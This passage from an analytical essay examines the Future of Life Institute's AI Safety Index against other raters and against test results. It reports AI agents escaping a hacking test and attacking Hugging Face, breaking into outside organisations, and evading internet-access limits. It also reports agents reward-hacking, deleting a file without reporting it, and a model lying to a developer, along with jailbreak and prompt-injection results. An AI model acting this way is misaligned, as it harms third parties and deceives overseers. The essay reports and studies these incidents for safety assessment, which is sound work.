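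Between those editions, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its overall score would fall by about that much. The institute seems to have been unsure of the grade, since its report gives OpenAI a C+ in the text and a C in the table. Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01 points, a difference that is even less meaningful.

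xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47 are too large to explain this way. xAI did worse in four domains. Reviewers criticised its Grok chatbot for the mass generation of sexual images of children, and xAI also skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B− in July 2026, even though the company had weakened its pause commitment in between. Reviewers criticised that change but liked the new framework's detailed thresholds and provision for outside reviews, which evidently outweighed it. The rise may have been tiny before rounding, but anyone who looked only at the letter grades would conclude that Anthropic's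 promises had become stronger.

### Whether other raters agree

SaferAI scores only companies' published frameworks. It rates each of 65 criteria on a scale from 0%, if the criterion is absent from the framework, to 100%, if the company has carried it out in an exemplary way (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). The table compares the five companies that all three raters cover.

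| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 27% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 21% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 5% | 22% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 3% | 18% |

All three rankings put Anthropic first and xAI last. The other two each differ from the Index by one swap between neighbours, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with it. Both swaps involve Google DeepMind, fairly clearly because AI Lab Watch gives credit for research, where DeepMind is strong, while SaferAI looks for commitments. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google makes few solid commitments despite doing some good safety research.

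The raters' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and takes much of its information on technical research from AI Lab Watch. All three also focus mostly on catastrophic risks.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index instead grades companies on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, labour and computing power. Its first edition, in October 2023, put Meta first with 54 points out of 100, ahead of OpenAI with 48 and Anthropic with 36. Meta had released the graded model for anyone to download, which makes many of these facts easier to disclose. Anthropic's lead in the safety gradings therefore depends on their covering safety practices rather than openness in general.

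Some of these ratings are going out of date. The Future of Life Institute lists SaferAI's ratings as updated in July 2026, but AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025. AI Safety Claims, a companion site where Stein-Perlman examined companies' arguments that their models were safe, stopped the same month. Stanford published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. An old rating can mislead badly in this field. Even the 2026 Index only includes evidence from up to five weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

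Two newer schemes test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. In the same week, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest because one of its founders, Zico Kolter, has chaired OpenAI's safety committee. These tests don't rely on what companies choose to reveal, but they can't show who has the power to stop a launch.

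### Marks for disclosure

The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. If two companies ran the same tests and only one reported them, that one would get the better grade. Raters have little choice, since giving credit for unseen work would reward companies for disclosing less. As a result, the Index measures visible engagement, and a company can raise its grade by publishing what it already does.

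Companies can also lose marks for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that some were finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute then told OpenAI to assess these risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing about this for reviewers to criticise.

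The survey raises a similar problem, because the five companies that answered it came first to fifth and the four that didn't came sixth to ninth. Answering surely helps, since 16 of the questions let companies describe whistleblowing rules they may not have published. Companies with good answers are also more likely to reply. Z.ai and Alibaba had almost the same score although only Z.ai answered, so not answering doesn't seem to lower a company's score drastically. The companies had about six weeks to reply, which seems long enough for a large AI company.

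Reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company when they had no evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there either. All three companies got an F. The 2020 survey's "unspecified" code raised the same problem, but readers cannot tell from a letter grade how little the reviewers knew.

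### Mistral and open models

Mistral objected that the Index suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers decide how to deploy these models and can add the safety controls they need. The company told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone.

Some indicators favour closed models. One is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is almost impossible to prevent once users have the model on their own computers. The institute also lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks miss, so Mistral gets no credit for reducing it. In 2023, experts were more divided on open release than on most practices, with 13.7% of Schuett and colleagues' respondents disagreeing with a rule against unsafe open-sourcing.

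But openness can't explain why Mistral came last. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models but ranked higher. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy and still keep its models open. A C instead of an F in one domain would have raised its score to at most 0.66, which is still an F. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey.

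It is also reasonable to expect more testing from open developers, because they can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tracker, which doesn't support Mistral's case. Customers might improve those results by adding safeguards, but they aren't obliged to add any.

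### Chinese companies and state rules

American companies mostly make voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies must comply with regulations. China requires AI services to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments before release and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A Chinese company that has published no safety framework may therefore be under stricter control than an American company with a long framework that it can rewrite.

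The institute gives reviewers a summary of China's rules for each domain, and the reviewers seem to have taken these rules into account. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. This makes it harder to argue that the Index ignores Chinese law. One could even complain that the companies get credit for engagement when they are only obeying the law.

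Chinese law also leaves out much of what the Index covers. According to the institute, China does not yet have a binding national rule that explicitly addresses risks from the most advanced AI, such as losing control of it. Reviewers described a company's choice to leave those risks to the government as "complete passivity".

### A rater that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to restrict the companies it grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It also runs the Statement on Superintelligence, which it describes in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) as a call to ban superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support.

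Two of the Index's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company can reasonably object to losing marks for declining to join its grader's campaign. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade, or at most about 0.14 points. That is enough to change a letter grade and is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, but it is far too little to lift xAI to Meta's level. The institute would lose very little information by dropping both indicators.

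The panel's views are harder to correct for. Reviewers who think racing towards superintelligence is reckless will probably give any company that does so low marks for existential safety, however good its research is. This probably lowers the grades more than it changes the ranking, since the same panel grades all nine companies. A reader who finds the panel too pessimistic could treat Anthropic's C+ as a B and still see a wide gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

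The institute publishes the evidence it gave reviewers, so critics can grade the companies themselves. They would also need each reviewer's grades to find out how much the results depend on who the reviewers were. The institute could publish these grades without names, or at least give the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

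## Whether measured engagement goes with safer conduct

A customer who picks Anthropic over xAI because one has a C+ and the other an F is relying on an argument like this:

1. A company that visibly engages with safety is putting real effort into it.
2. That effort lowers the risk from the company's systems.
3. So the company that engages more is the safer one.

The first premise is doubtful because how much a company publishes may not match how much safety work it does. Even the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' business practices or the laws they backed. However, the grades also draw on test results, which are harder to produce without effort.

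The second premise is truer of some problems than others. Engineers know how to build better filters against dangerous requests, so a company that spends more on them will probably get better ones. Alignment is different, because a company could double its spending on it and be no safer. Thezvi quotes David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, as calling alignment a science problem, not an engineering one, and saying "we don't know how" to solve it.

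Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because effort makes a company safer than it would otherwise have been, not necessarily safer than its rivals. For example, if a careful company's powerful models create 10 units of risk and its safeguards remove 80% of it, 2 units remain. A careless company that removes none of its risk is still less dangerous if its weak models create only 1 unit.

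### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the institute's AI Safety Index, and both had serious accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. METR investigated and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack did little tangible damage. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training.

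Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations in three incidents during its own hacking tests. Semafor notes that neither company's models made an obvious attempt to con people during these break-ins.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did see such attempts. During its tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unsanctioned action against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos tried to trick a software developer, then lied that it was an innocent mistake. AISI was testing the models' ability to attack, so some aggression was part of the task. But Anthropic's published specification for Claude says it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The Index gives Anthropic credit for publishing that specification, which is useful because it lets outsiders see when a model has broken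 a rule. But a company gets this credit whether or not its models follow the rules.

An AI system can contribute to harm without escaping. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. If the link is real, this was far worse than any of the break-ins, but a list of rogue agents would not include it.

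### Why counting incidents can't settle the question

It would be easy to conclude from these accidents that high grades are worthless, or even a warning sign. But the number of incidents the public hears about depends on much more than how careful a company is. On average, it is

$$N \times p \times d \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of times the company runs its agents, $p$ is the chance that a run leads to a break-in, $d$ is the share of break-ins that someone notices, and $r$ is the share of those that become public. The table shows two hypothetical companies.

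| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Chance of a break-in per run | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Expected break-ins | 10 | 5 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 20% |
| Share of those made public | 100% | 50% |
| Expected public incidents | 9 | 0.5 |

The careless company's agents are ten times as dangerous per run, but the public hears about 18 times as many incidents at the careful company. The careful company also causes twice as many break-ins in total, which matters to the victims because its low rate per run doesn't help them.

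OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" around eight times as much effective computing power as the Chinese company DeepSeek had in total, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. DeepSeek can't run nearly as many powerful agents as OpenAI, so it has fewer chances for an accident. Its agents may also be less able to break into computer systems.

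DeepSeek also discloses less. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card for a model released in December 2025. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Either way, the lack of reported incidents at DeepSeek is poor evidence that its agents behave well.

However, companies don't fully control what becomes public. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on the 21st. Victims can report a break-in whatever the attacker's disclosure policy, if they notice it and can work out who was responsible.

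### The same tests for every company

Outside testers can remove some of these distortions by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, reports on 78 models and covers nine kinds of risk, from chemical weapons to bias. The company keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. It also holds public competitions to find new attacks. In the latest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% worked.

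The benchmark closest to the summer's accidents measures reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system with a shortcut, or crosses a boundary, instead of doing the job properly. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows some of the results beside the companies' Index scores from July.

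| Model | Company | Index score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.66 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% |
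| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Ranking each company by its best model in the table gives the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI. The Index has the same order with the top two swapped, a Spearman correlation of 0.8. But four of the 24 possible orders of four companies would match the Index at least this closely, so there is a one in six chance of such a match by luck.

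Results also differ widely within companies. Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best, and more often than xAI's. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. A buyer would therefore learn more from a model's own result than from its maker's grade. However, small gaps between models mean little because the estimates are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

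The order changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to these attacks, although the Index ranks the company third.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers. Zico Kolter has ties to both Gray Swan and OpenAI, so OpenAI's first place on cheating would be more convincing if someone unconnected with either company reproduced it. Nvidia is helping Gray Swan build 12 more benchmarks, yet one of Nvidia's models did very badly on prompt injection, which is a small sign that Gray Swan doesn't favour its partners.

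### Safeguards that held and safeguards that didn't

The clearest match with the grades comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. It tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, looking for "universal jailbreaks", which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a category such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,200 wasn't enough to find one for either Claude or GPT.

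This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for misuse. FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and says that existing engineering can stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI had evidently done that engineering, and it made a large difference.

But FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum. If every attack had the same chance of success, 1,500 failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 0.2%, and a skilled attacker can do better than a standard set of attacks. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but AISI couldn't run the tests needed to confirm this.

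AISI has also measured cheating in its hacking tests, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. It ran each model 475 times. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, compared with 9.1% and 7.8% for two Anthropic models. Overall, OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7% of runs and Anthropic's in 8.4%. This order matches the Index's but contradicts Gray Swan's. The most likely reasons for the contradiction are that AISI tested older models and only tested hacking. These results can't show whether companies with low grades do worse, because all five models came from the two companies with the highest grades.

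The models often failed to report that they had cheated. Monitoring may still catch many cases, because models tend to describe their actions in their written reasoning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the researcher Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. The models often presented the cheating as legitimate problem-solving.

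Developers have also tested each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with some external safeguards switched off, and judged the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be aligned at least as well as its own. It was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Index score that July was 2.64 and OpenAI's was 2.10, so the scores would not have predicted the result for o3 and o4-mini. That result is more believable because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor.

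A year later, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. It deliberately looked for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions and describes its findings as a snapshot. Such a search is good for revealing what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often each company's models misbehave in ordinary use.

Overall, the tests support a rough distinction between the top two companies and xAI. They don't establish that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's, and Google's results vary too much for one grade to describe them. The grades also agree with the test results partly because the Index's reviewers see benchmark results before they grade.

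### Making a dangerous race respectable

Even if careful companies build better-behaved models than careless ones, their engagement with safety could still make the world more dangerous. On this view, the main danger is the race to build ever more powerful AI, and careful developers help keep it going by making it respectable. A researcher who would never join a reckless company may join one with a safety framework and then spend years making its models more capable. Officials who see published tests and outside experts may feel less need to step in.

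Some evidence supports the part about talent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the company's safety practices attract recruits. Worry about safety has also helped create competitors, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

The release of GPT-5.5 illustrates how safety work can reassure people without restraining companies. OpenAI could truthfully say that a government institute had tested the model, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. Transformer points out that companies have no obligation to listen to such testers.

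Safety language can have a similar effect. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regrets helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice that Robinson objected to. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he still thinks companies should learn from experience, but believes the term ended up "giving license to sloppiness" because companies used it to justify shipping products with faults they already knew about. thezvi also quotes a reply from roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if building much larger models has now become too dangerous, people found this out through the release of earlier ones. The two disagree partly about what the term means, and roon's reply doesn't answer Brundage's complaint about known faults.

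Altman has made a related accusation against Anthropic. Discussing Claude Mythos, he said that "fear-based marketing" was probably the best way to justify leaving AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy. He was criticising a competitor, so his motives are suspect. The accusation could equally apply to OpenAI, which also warns that its models are dangerous and restricts access to their most powerful abilities.

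### The reply

Defenders of careful developers answer that the race would continue without them, and that they can improve it only by being near the front. Such developers can show that a safeguard works at full scale, which makes it harder for others to claim it is impossible. FAR.AI's results are a good example, because its minimum standard requires companies to withstand attacks that other frontier developers already defend against. If every model had failed, Google and xAI could have blamed the state of the technology.

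Practices spread between companies, as safety frameworks did. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators and has since announced that it will allow "at least some form" of them.

Bad practices, such as weaker promises to pause, can spread in the same way. Careful developers also have limited influence over a company that ignores them. Transformer argues that DeepSeek's apparent neglect of testing strengthens the case for American companies to race and cut corners, because dangerous models would exist whatever American companies did.

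The objection seems strongest against safety work that reassures the public but gives nobody the power to stop a release. It is much weaker against safeguards that outsiders have tested and competitors can copy. The two sides also disagree about what would have happened otherwise, which is harder to check. If Anthropic had never existed, its researchers might have left the field, or they might have built the same models at OpenAI and Google.

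### Evidence that could decide it

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a small test of whether careful developers influence their competitors. If they do, some rivals should delay their own training or adopt the measures Anthropic puts in place. The objection looks stronger if rivals mainly use the time to catch up and Anthropic then resumes at full speed with a better reputation. One delay can't settle the question, because rivals have their own reasons to speed up or slow down. It would help to record, for many practices, whether competitors adopted each one after a careful company did, or only after an accident or a new law.

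Better evidence about talent would come from asking researchers, when they accept a job, what they would have done if the company had no safety programme, and then checking what they work on two years later. The objection would be stronger if many would have stayed out of the industry and now do capability work, and much weaker if nearly all would have joined another leading developer.

Researchers could test the effect on public opinion by showing one randomly chosen group a company's safety record and another only a description of its products, then asking both whether they support binding limits on AI development. If the group that saw the safety record was less willing to support limits, that would be direct evidence that engagement makes the race respectable. Legislators and their staff would be better subjects than the general public, though harder to recruit.

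Researchers would need different figures to find out whether the more engaged companies are safer. Companies would have to report how many times they ran their agents, how closely they monitored them and how many runs went wrong. Researchers could then check whether, among companies with similarly capable models, a higher grade predicted a lower incident rate over the following year. Embedded evaluators are well placed to collect these numbers, as long as the companies let them publish the total number of runs along with the failures.
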